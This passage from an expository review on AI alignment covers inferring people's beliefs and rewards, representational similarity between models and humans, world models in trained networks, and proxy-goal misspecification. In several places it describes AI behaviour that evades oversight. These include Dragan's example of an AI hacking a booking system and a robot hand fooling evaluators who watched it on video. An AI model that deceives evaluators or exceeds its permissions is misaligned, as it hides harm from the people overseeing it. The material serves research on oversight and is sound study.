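| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and at 0.76 with inference of the reward alone. Each correlation comes from only four kinds of walker. The 70% in the hard case is better evidence, because people who ignored the walker's beliefs would mostly have answered "yellow". However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to them. The study therefore shows that people can take this possibility into account when told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The algorithm had similar help, since it had to infer only whether the walker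 understood notches. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features that a person might overlook.

The paper also gives a limit on how much reward an AI can lose by ignoring a person's simplified picture:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last factor measures the largest difference between the true dynamics T and what the person believes they are. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the person assigns 5% of the probability to the wrong outcomes of some action, which makes the last factor 0.1. The limit is then 9 times R_max, and even a perfect policy earns at most 10 times R_max in total. A small mistake by the person could therefore make the AI lose a great deal of reward, though the formula doesn't show how often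 this would happen.

### Recovering what a person believes

When nobody can list in advance what a person might believe about how the world works, an observer has to estimate those beliefs from behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this in two steps. They first watch a person attempt tasks whose goals they already know, and look for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use those dynamics to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. A record of what happened after each action isn't enough for the first step, because it shows the real dynamics rather than the ones the person expected.

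The AI also needs to watch the person do more than one task. If someone is trying to reach a flag, a belief that every key leads straight to the flag would explain any sequence of key presses. With several flags in different places, that explanation fails because a single set of beliefs has to explain all the attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to results that some real action could produce. This sometimes helped when the person's errors followed the same pattern everywhere.

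In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with mistaken beliefs about what the buttons did. Pressing "left", for example, might move the user down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from the user's moves. Once Reddy and colleagues' method had recovered the user's beliefs, the same algorithm inferred accurate rewards. They also tried estimating beliefs and rewards simultaneously, without any tasks whose goals were known. This did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

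Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play best fit the dynamics of a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues used these inferred dynamics to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With its help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

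The improvement suggests the recovered dynamics were useful, but they may not be what the players believed. As Reddy and colleagues note, someone may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. A player who understands the game's speed but can't react in time might also look like someone who thinks the game is slow. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made landing easier regardless of what players believed.

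The cause of a player's mistakes matters if an AI is meant to correct them. Telling players how strong gravity is would help those who underestimate it, but not those who press the keys too slowly.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person believes can't always identify that person's reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. Some differences between these functions never affect what an agent should do, while others start to matter when the environment changes.

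Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes how options rank, just as converting prices from dollars to cents never changes which purchase costs more.

Another harmless change to the reward is potential shaping. It assigns each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a hallway and 0 elsewhere. A robot then gets an extra 9 points when it enters the hallway and loses 10 points when it leaves one step later. The loss counts as 0.9 · 10 = 9 at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel. Potential shaping leaves the best policy the same whatever the environment's dynamics.

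However, this depends on the discount factor. For an agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.8, the later loss counts as only 8 points. The agent then gains a point for each visit and may detour through the hallway to get it.

The third kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Suppose a person can choose between action a, which leads to state s1 or state s2 with equal probability, and action b, which always gives a reward of 0.8. One possible reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 2 for s1 and 0 for s2. Under both, action a gives an average reward of 1, so it is better than b.

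Nobody could tell these reward functions apart by watching the person, even when they make mistakes. With β = 10, the behavioural model predicts that someone with either reward function will choose action a about 88% of the time. But suppose the environment changes so that action a leads to s2 with probability 0.9.

| Reward for s1 and s2 | Value of a before the change | Value of a after the change | Value of b | Best action after the change |
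|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | a |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.2 | 0.8 | b |

If an AI has learned the first reward function but the person's true one is the second, the AI will keep choosing a and get an average of 0.2 when it could have had 0.8. The agents in the medical example wanted the same thing but disagreed about causes. Here both agents can know the new probabilities exactly and still choose differently because they want different things.

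A much smaller change could have the same effect. Suppose the rewards are 12 for s1 and −10 for s2, which also average 1. If the probability of s2 rises from 0.50 to just 0.51, the value of a falls to 0.49 · 12 − 0.51 · 10 = 0.78, and b becomes the better action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. For the standard behavioural models, any change in the dynamics, however small, leaves some reward functions that fit the training behaviour perfectly but disagree as much as possible about which policies are better. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference.

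In the extreme case, an outcome can't happen in training, so its probability is zero and changing its reward has no effect on the average. A leaded glass was such an outcome in the original kitchen, so watching the owner there could not have revealed whether she would give it a reward of 1 or −10.

| Difference between two reward functions | When it is harmless |
|---|---|
| One is a positive multiple of the other | Always |
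| Potential shaping | While the discount factor stays the same |
| S′-redistribution | While the dynamics stay the same |
| Any reward for an outcome that can't happen | While the outcome remains impossible |

An observer can resolve some of this ambiguity by asking the person to compare s1 directly with s2. A person with rewards of 1 and 1 will be indifferent, while a person with rewards of 2 and 0 will prefer s1. Watching the person in a second environment with different probabilities can also help. The ambiguity from redistribution disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, as many studies assume. But people usually care about where their actions lead, so this assumption may be false in the cases where the ambiguity matters.

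### When the observer is slightly wrong

So far the observer has known the dynamics that the person uses to plan. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for the standard behavioural models, however small the observer's error about these dynamics, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one.

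The same two actions show why. Suppose the person's rewards are 12 and −10 and she thinks s1 and s2 are equally likely, so she chooses a. An observer that thinks she gives s2 a probability of 0.51 will calculate that someone with these rewards would choose b. If the observer expects her to act optimally, it will rule out her true reward function.

Skalse and Abate point out that misjudging how often a person makes random mistakes is much less serious than misjudging what she believes. An observer who thinks β is 5 when it is really 10 will think every difference in value is twice as large as it is, but will still rank every policy correctly.

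These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't show that a typical small error leads to a terrible result. Experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, found that misspecified models of people can lead to large errors, but that better models reduce them. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of the negative results. In the example, if the rewards for s1 and s2 must lie between 0 and 2, raising the probability of s2 from 0.50 to 0.51 can reduce the value of a from 1 to no less than 0.98, and a remains the better action. But the true reward function has to be within the limits. If some outcome is a catastrophe, limits that exclude very low rewards would only hide the danger.

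### Feedback about something that did not happen

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems do, but people rate what they think happened. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what evaluators believe happened and treating their feedback as a judgment of that. If an evaluator approves because she thinks the hand grasped the ball, the AI should learn that grasping the ball is good.

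Lang and Forré describe each episode by features, such as "grasped" and "in front of the ball". Let λ(ω) be the extent to which feature ω was really present, and ε(ω) the extent to which the evaluator thinks it was. If R(ω) is how much she likes the feature, then

true value = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

feedback = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω)

An AI that treats the feedback as the true value assumes that ε and λ are the same. If it instead knows ε, it can try to solve the second equation for R and substitute the result into the first.

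Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to a grasp and 0 to a hand that is only in front of the ball. She sees a misleading video, thinks it shows a grasp, and scores it 1. The AI knows what she believes, so it learns that R(grasped) = 1, but it learns nothing about R(in front). Another video might leave her undecided, so she assigns each feature a strength of 0.5 and scores the episode 0.5. The AI can then solve 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · R(in front) = 0.5 to get R(in front) = 0, so it knows both values even though she never saw clearly what the hand was doing.

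Lang and Forré prove that the true value of every possible episode can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs about all the videos, taken together, cover every combination of features that could really occur. The beliefs cover a combination if it is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes occurred. If no video makes her think of some feature, her feedback contains no information about it.

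The evaluator's exact features are also unknown in practice. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can replace hers if a linear translation converts them into hers. For example, an AI might record how hard the fingers press on the ball and how far the ball has risen, and "grasped" might be half of one plus half of the other. The same weights must work for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. These requirements are stricter than those for the translations between world-models described earlier. For instance, whether tea is too hot to drink can be computed from its temperature, but not by a linear formula, so the AI would need a separate feature for it.

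Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models to find such features, since other researchers have found linear maps from these representations to concepts that people understand. They present the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it. It requires an AI that can predict what a person would believe. In the guarded vault, this ability was a problem because the AI gave those predictions as its answers, but here the predictions would be used only to interpret the person's feedback.

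### Why uncertainty is not enough

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) recommends that an AI consider several reward functions when it can't be sure what people want. Dragan notes that this helps when several explanations fit the feedback, as when people like an answer that happens to contain an emoji, but not when the feedback is systematically wrong.

In one of Dragan's examples, a person asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees that she has a reservation and approves, but she would have objected if she had known about the hacking.

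Suppose the AI starts out 99% confident that she objects to hacking. It assumes that she sees everything and would approve of a hacked booking 5% of the time if she objected to hacking and 95% of the time if she didn't mind. Each approval makes the odds that she doesn't mind 19 times higher, so after three approvals the AI is nearly 99% confident that she doesn't mind. The AI handled its uncertainty properly throughout, but its model of her was wrong.

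An AI that knows she can't see the hacking would expect her to approve whether or not she objects to it, so after three approvals it would still be 99% confident that she objects. It would avoid the wrong lesson, but it would learn nothing new about her view of hacking. To learn more, it would have to tell her how it got the table.

Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says that around 2015 she worried that a cleaning robot might not know that people would want it to leave a house of cards standing. She now expects capable models to know such things, and worries instead that developers still train them towards a reward function learned from flawed feedback. She considers asking the model what people want a promising alternative. But when she tried this in 2024 with a question about making people merely think they were happy, a model rejected the idea when asked to explain its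 answer and accepted it when asked only for yes or no.

Like a proxy goal, a reward function learned from feedback can fail after a shift. Dragan points out that training may include a harmful feature only in small amounts. A little persuasion is useful in a tutor, for example, so training might reward persuasion without including cases where a lot of it is bad. An AI that plans well could find the harmful options when it gets new information or more time, or when the dynamics change.

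### What joint inference cannot identify

Inferring beliefs and goals together avoids the mistake of treating everyone as well informed. But as in the guessing example, different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same choices. Suppose s2 is worth 0 and a person treats action a as worth 1. She might think s1 has a probability of 0.5 and value it at 2, or think it has a probability of 0.1 and value it at 10. She will make the same choices between a and b in either case, no matter how often an observer watches her.

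If the true probability is 0.1, telling her so could separate the two explanations. If she values s1 at 2, she would switch to b, because a is now worth only 0.2 to her. She would stay with a if she values s1 at 10, since in that case she already believed the probability was 0.1. The test also assumes that she trusts the information and takes it into account.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a broader result in 2018, which Skalse and Abate summarise in their work on partial identifiability. An algorithm that learns a person's reward function and behavioural model together from a single stream of data, and prefers the simplest combined explanation, can never rule out some unsatisfactory explanations. For instance, a person who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's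 work to support their finding that estimating beliefs and rewards simultaneously did much worse.

The successful methods therefore rely on information that behaviour doesn't supply. Reddy and colleagues had tasks with known goals, Rane and colleagues had a short list of possible pictures, and Lang and Forré assume a model of the evaluator's beliefs. If this information is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong even if it fits the person's behaviour as well as the true goal does.

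Even a perfect account of someone's beliefs leaves out what she would want if she knew more. If a robot's owner has never heard of lead, her choices can't show how much she would mind it, even if the robot correctly infers that she hasn't heard of it. The robot can reasonably guess that she would avoid lead, since she avoids other things that make people ill, but the guess depends on treating lead as similar to those things.

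For less obvious cases, the robot could explain the new facts and ask. But how it explains them may affect her answer. Dragan notes that what people want changes over time and that AI systems might influence those changes. In Dragan's booking example, the AI could also have talked the person into eating somewhere else, and the person would have approved of that too.

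## How far human and machine representations differ in practice

Both the robot's guess that its owner would avoid lead and Lang and Forré's method for interpreting feedback work only if the AI represents things in a similar enough way to people. Researchers can test how far real systems do this by measuring representational alignment, which is how similarly two systems represent the same things.

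### How researchers score similarity

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers. Comparing two networks' lists number by number tells us little, because one network may use more numbers than the other or mix them differently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, instead compare how each network arranges a set of items. They describe the arrangement by a kernel, which is a table with one similarity for every pair of items:

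K(i, j) = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩

Here f(x_i) is the network's list for item i. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Experimenters have to ask people which items seem similar. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least well, which amounts to judging that the other two are the most similar pair. Experimenters can therefore give a network the same task by finding the pair with the highest similarity in its table and taking the third item as its answer. Guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

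Suppose the items are a glass of pure water, a glass of clear water with lead in it, and a glass of cloudy water. If the robot's owner knows what is in them, she groups the two unsafe glasses and picks the pure one as the odd one out. A network that represents only appearance groups the two clear glasses and picks the cloudy one. If a dog replaced the leaded glass, both would pick the dog. The score therefore depends on which items the experimenters choose, and a high average can hide disagreement about the few items that matter after the environment changes.

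Scores that compare two tables also differ in what they count as a match. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every entry and is highest when the two tables have the same overall pattern. The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at each item's k closest neighbours in networks A and B, and averages the share that the two networks have in common:

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

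For example, one network might place a kettle, a mug, a dog and a cat at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another might place them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, so with k = 1 the score is perfect. But the gap between the mug and the dog is 9 in the first network and 2 in the second.

### Do networks come to represent things alike?

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker models did.

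They then compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text. Each vision model received pictures from Wikipedia and each language model received the captions, and each model's representations gave a table of how similar the items were to one another. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its table matched those of the vision models.

Huh and colleagues suggest that one reason representations converge is that every extra task rules out some of them, so few remain that work for many tasks at once. This loosely resembles the theorem that an agent robust to enough shifts must have learned the causal model. They also note that systems with different senses may never converge completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

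*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. CKA tends to rise with the number of features in a network relative to the number of items tested, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

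To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the items so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and recalculate the score each time. They then count only the part of the real score above what shuffling usually produces. If the real score is 0.60 and only 5% of shuffled scores exceed 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no alignment after the correction. More capable networks therefore match more closely in which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they match in how far apart items are.

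Gröger and colleagues don't know why, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a possible reason in a simplified mathematical model. Two learners with different training objectives can learn the same relation through different increasing functions, much as one person might record distances and another their squares. With enough data, the learners agree on the order of the distances but not on the geometry.

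Methods such as Lang and Forré's need a linear translation, which can be missing even when two networks agree on every nearest neighbour. In the example above, no linear formula turns 0, 1, 10 and 11 into 0, 1, 3 and 4.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from shared design features or from how CKA is calculated. The paper concludes that training made the networks less alike, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because raw CKA also depends on a network's width.

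*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a high score may reflect a chance correlation instead of a shared representation of anything. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations to carry out tasks.

### Comparing machines with people

Networks could also converge with one another without becoming more like people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared vision models with human similarity judgements, including odd-one-out choices. A model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others poorly, such as those related to royalty or sport.

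The most extensive comparison of language models with humans uses behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to what a participant did next. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted participants' behaviour better than the assistants developers had made by training them further.

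The difference was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it appeared in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. It was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's typical errors, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

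*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly finds that training a model on people's preferences doesn't by itself make its responses more human-like and can make them less so. But when the researchers trained models directly on human responses, the models' responses became harder to tell apart from people's. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted human behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did.

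Reasoning better than people doesn't make an AI a worse assistant. This difference matters more when the AI has to work out what someone believes, as in joint inference, because an AI that expects sound reasoning may misread a person who has made a mistake. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and similar details hardly improved their predictions, so an AI may need to know more about its owner to predict what she will do. These studies measure only how well models predict or imitate behaviour, so they don't show what concepts a model uses or what it would pursue.

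### The taxi driver's map

A system can perform well while its model of the world seems badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks built like language models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

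Predicting a legal next move can be weak evidence of a good world-model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test, which measured whether the network treats two routes alike when they end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one such route is legal after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that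 do not exist.

The weakness appeared when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue. Without these detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, this fell to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network did far better, with 74% of its routes valid even when three turns in four were replaced, probably because its training had included many more unusual situations.

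Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could identify almost every intersection from this activity. They also replaced the network's record of its position with an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the network take the correct turn from that intersection in at least one journey. They also found evidence that the network represented which streets connect which intersections.

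According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network had trouble keeping track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a long journey is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's signal can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these mistakes.

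The network can make the same illegal turn because its internal map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on an accurate map. The reconstructed map was based only on the network's output, so it could not show which was the cause. Beckmann and colleagues analyzed the random-walk network in detail, but the much more fragile network trained on shortest routes may have failed for another reason.

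Either way, these failures show a loss of competence rather than a change of goal. A network can send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist while still aiming for the same destination. Beckmann and colleagues came closer to changing the goal by altering what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places. When they fixed it to north, the taxi headed north. The map stayed the same in both cases. Because they altered the compass by hand, the experiment doesn't show that a change of environment would have the same effect.

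### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, without a correct theory of the forces involved. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

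They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁ · m₂ / r²

The network made poor predictions from a small number of examples, which should have been enough if it already used Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One formula depended only on the mass of one body. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

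The same study found a more systematic pattern in the board game Othello. When a trained network tried to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got some pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. It had learned the distinctions its training required and was less accurate about others. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations. Many of the network's mistakes are therefore harmless, because when it confuses two of these intersections, the turn it makes is legal at both.

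The legal moves are a function of the network's variables, but the full board may not be. Those variables are enough for someone who only wants legal moves. But two boards with the same legal moves can have different players in the lead, so someone who cares about the score needs a distinction the network may have lost. Networks that made better use of the true board when learning from small new datasets also adapted better to tasks such as judging who had more pieces.

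Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why Newton's law had not appeared in the earlier network. Part of the reason was that the network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

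What their network learned depended on how many earlier positions it could see. With 100, its internal activity represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With only two, it represented the forces better than the dimensions. The first network's representation was closer to Kepler's account of orbits and the second's to Newton's, although both networks had the same kind of data and the same task.

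The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the one that represented the forces less well. The difference might matter if a collision knocked a planet off course, because the planet's earlier positions would not lie on its new orbit but the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to work better in unfamiliar conditions, but describe this as speculation.

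The errors about force are again errors of knowledge. These networks only predict and never had to choose between outcomes. An agent that used one to steer a spacecraft could miss its target badly while still trying to reach it.

### Concepts that people lack

Machines may also have concepts that people don't. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when they seem to share a concept. Its best evidence comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player, for concepts that human chess lacked. They then taught some of them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles.

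This study is small, but it shows that people can sometimes learn concepts that are unfamiliar to them. It also distinguishes concepts from goals unusually clearly, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters both aimed to win at chess, even though AlphaZero had concepts that the grandmasters lacked.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will close the gap automatically. Models may look more human for a while as they get better at human tasks, but a system that outperforms people probably relies on things people don't yet understand. This argument is about future systems, and the paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ. If the argument is right, the similarity between networks that Huh and colleagues found could keep increasing while the networks became less like people.

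They propose inventing new words for such concepts. They train a new entry in a language model's vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that people can use the word in ordinary instructions. One of their words stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name makes it easy to forget that the neuron may respond to something slightly different, just as clarity could be mistaken for safety in the training kitchen.

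### Does similarity help after a shift?

If differences in representation cause problems, making a network's representations more human-like should help. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested this with vision models. People organise concepts in levels, so that a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, but the models did not capture all these levels well. The researchers trained a teacher network to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to reshape the representations of other networks. The reshaped networks matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on a range of standard tasks, including some with images unlike those they had trained on.

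The effect of reshaping a network's representations to match human judgements depends on the method. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that simply fitting a network to those judgements disrupted its fine distinctions between similar images and made it less useful. Performance improved when they changed the overall arrangement of the images but preserved each image's neighbours.

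Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models on tasks with only a few examples to learn from. Models with high or low similarity to people tended to learn better than those in between, so more similarity did not always help. A simple case gives some intuition for this. If a learner disagreed with people on every yes-or-no comparison, it could be right each time by reversing its answers, but reversing would not help a learner that agreed half the time.

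The most human-like models were also more robust to unusual images and to shifts in the data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation. A developer who made a very unusual network slightly more human-like could therefore make it worse at learning from few examples. The study compares existing models that differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from similarity itself.

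These studies measure whether a network identifies images correctly, not which of two goals it pursues when both fit its training equally well. Better accuracy after a shift would help the mistaken robot, but would not by itself help the clarity-seeking one.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) had agents choose among actions described in words, with rewards based on people's judgements of qualities such as honesty and fairness. Agents learned these values better, and chose fewer harmful actions while learning, when their similarity judgements were closer to those of people. This makes sense if agents use similarity to generalise. An agent that has learned that people disapprove of lying about money will learn sooner to avoid lying about health if it treats the two as similar.

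But here the rewards came from the human values the agent was meant to learn, whereas in the kitchen they fit both safety and clarity. A human-like representation might make safety easier to learn, or it might make no difference because clarity is an equally human concept. An experiment could settle this by training two agents, one with reshaped representations and one without, on rewards that fit two goals, and then changing the environment so that the goals require different actions. The maze with the yellow gem and the red line would be a simple place to start, provided the designers decided beforehand which object they wanted the agent to pursue.

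### The case for less similarity

Brian Cheung, who co-wrote *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026) that some differences between machines and people are desirable. He accepts that resemblance to the human brain is a useful sign of progress while machines are less capable than people. Once machines are as capable as people, he argues, making them process information as people do would limit them to what people can do.

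Cheung's main example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts. A human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, but it helped AlphaGo win. He concludes that researchers should ask whether a system achieves the goals people care about, not whether it thinks as they do.

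Move 37 supports the claim that an agent can pursue a familiar goal using an unfamiliar representation. However, Go has fixed rules and an agreed winner, so anyone could check at the end of the game that the move had worked. The people watching the guarded vault have no such check, so they couldn't tell a strange plan that protects the diamond from one that swaps it for a fake.

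## When a difference becomes dangerous

The harm from an agent's mistake depends on how badly the agent misunderstands its situation, what is lost, whether anyone can undo the mistake, and how soon someone notices. A strange move in Go can lose one game at most, and the players can start another. A strange plan for the guarded vault can lose the diamond for good, even if the agent's misunderstanding is no worse.

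If lead turns up in the kitchen one day in twenty, a robot that knows nothing about lead still does the right thing by filling a clear glass. But if a leaded glass had a utility of −1,000 instead of −10, the expected utility would fall from 0.45 to 0.95 − 50, or about −49. The robot's ignorance would then be dangerous, even though its world-model and the chance of lead hadn't changed.

Suppose lead is always present, a leaded glass again has a utility of −10, and the robot brings three glasses a day. If the first glass made the owner ill at once, she would stop the robot and lose only 10 units of utility. If the effects took a year to appear, she would drink 1,095 glasses and lose 10,950.

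### When a goal leaves something out

An agent can also turn a small difference in goals into a large one by pursuing its own goal harder. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so eventually one can increase only if another decreases.

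Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only A + B. Suppose that A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0.

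| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | System's score (A + B) | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the system | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system's score rises at every stage, but the designer's utility peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude the system was working well.

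Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point by an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility the designer gains from spending one more unit of the shared resource on it. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, shifting a little of the resource from diversity to revenue gains about 0.5 utility per unit and loses only about 0.07. When all four attributes reach 5, the gain and the loss are both 0.1, and any further shift lowers the designer's utility.

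If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute its goal omits will provably be at its minimum. Otherwise, in the example, the system could give up some of the remaining well-being for more revenue. This need not be a disaster. The designer in the example ends up only about 2 below the starting point because well-being can't fall below 0.

Unlimited harm requires two further conditions. First, at least one attribute omitted from the robot's goal must be able to fall far enough. Second, the possible states that reach any given level of utility must lie within a limited range, so that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually reduce the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes its goal mentions and however it optimises.

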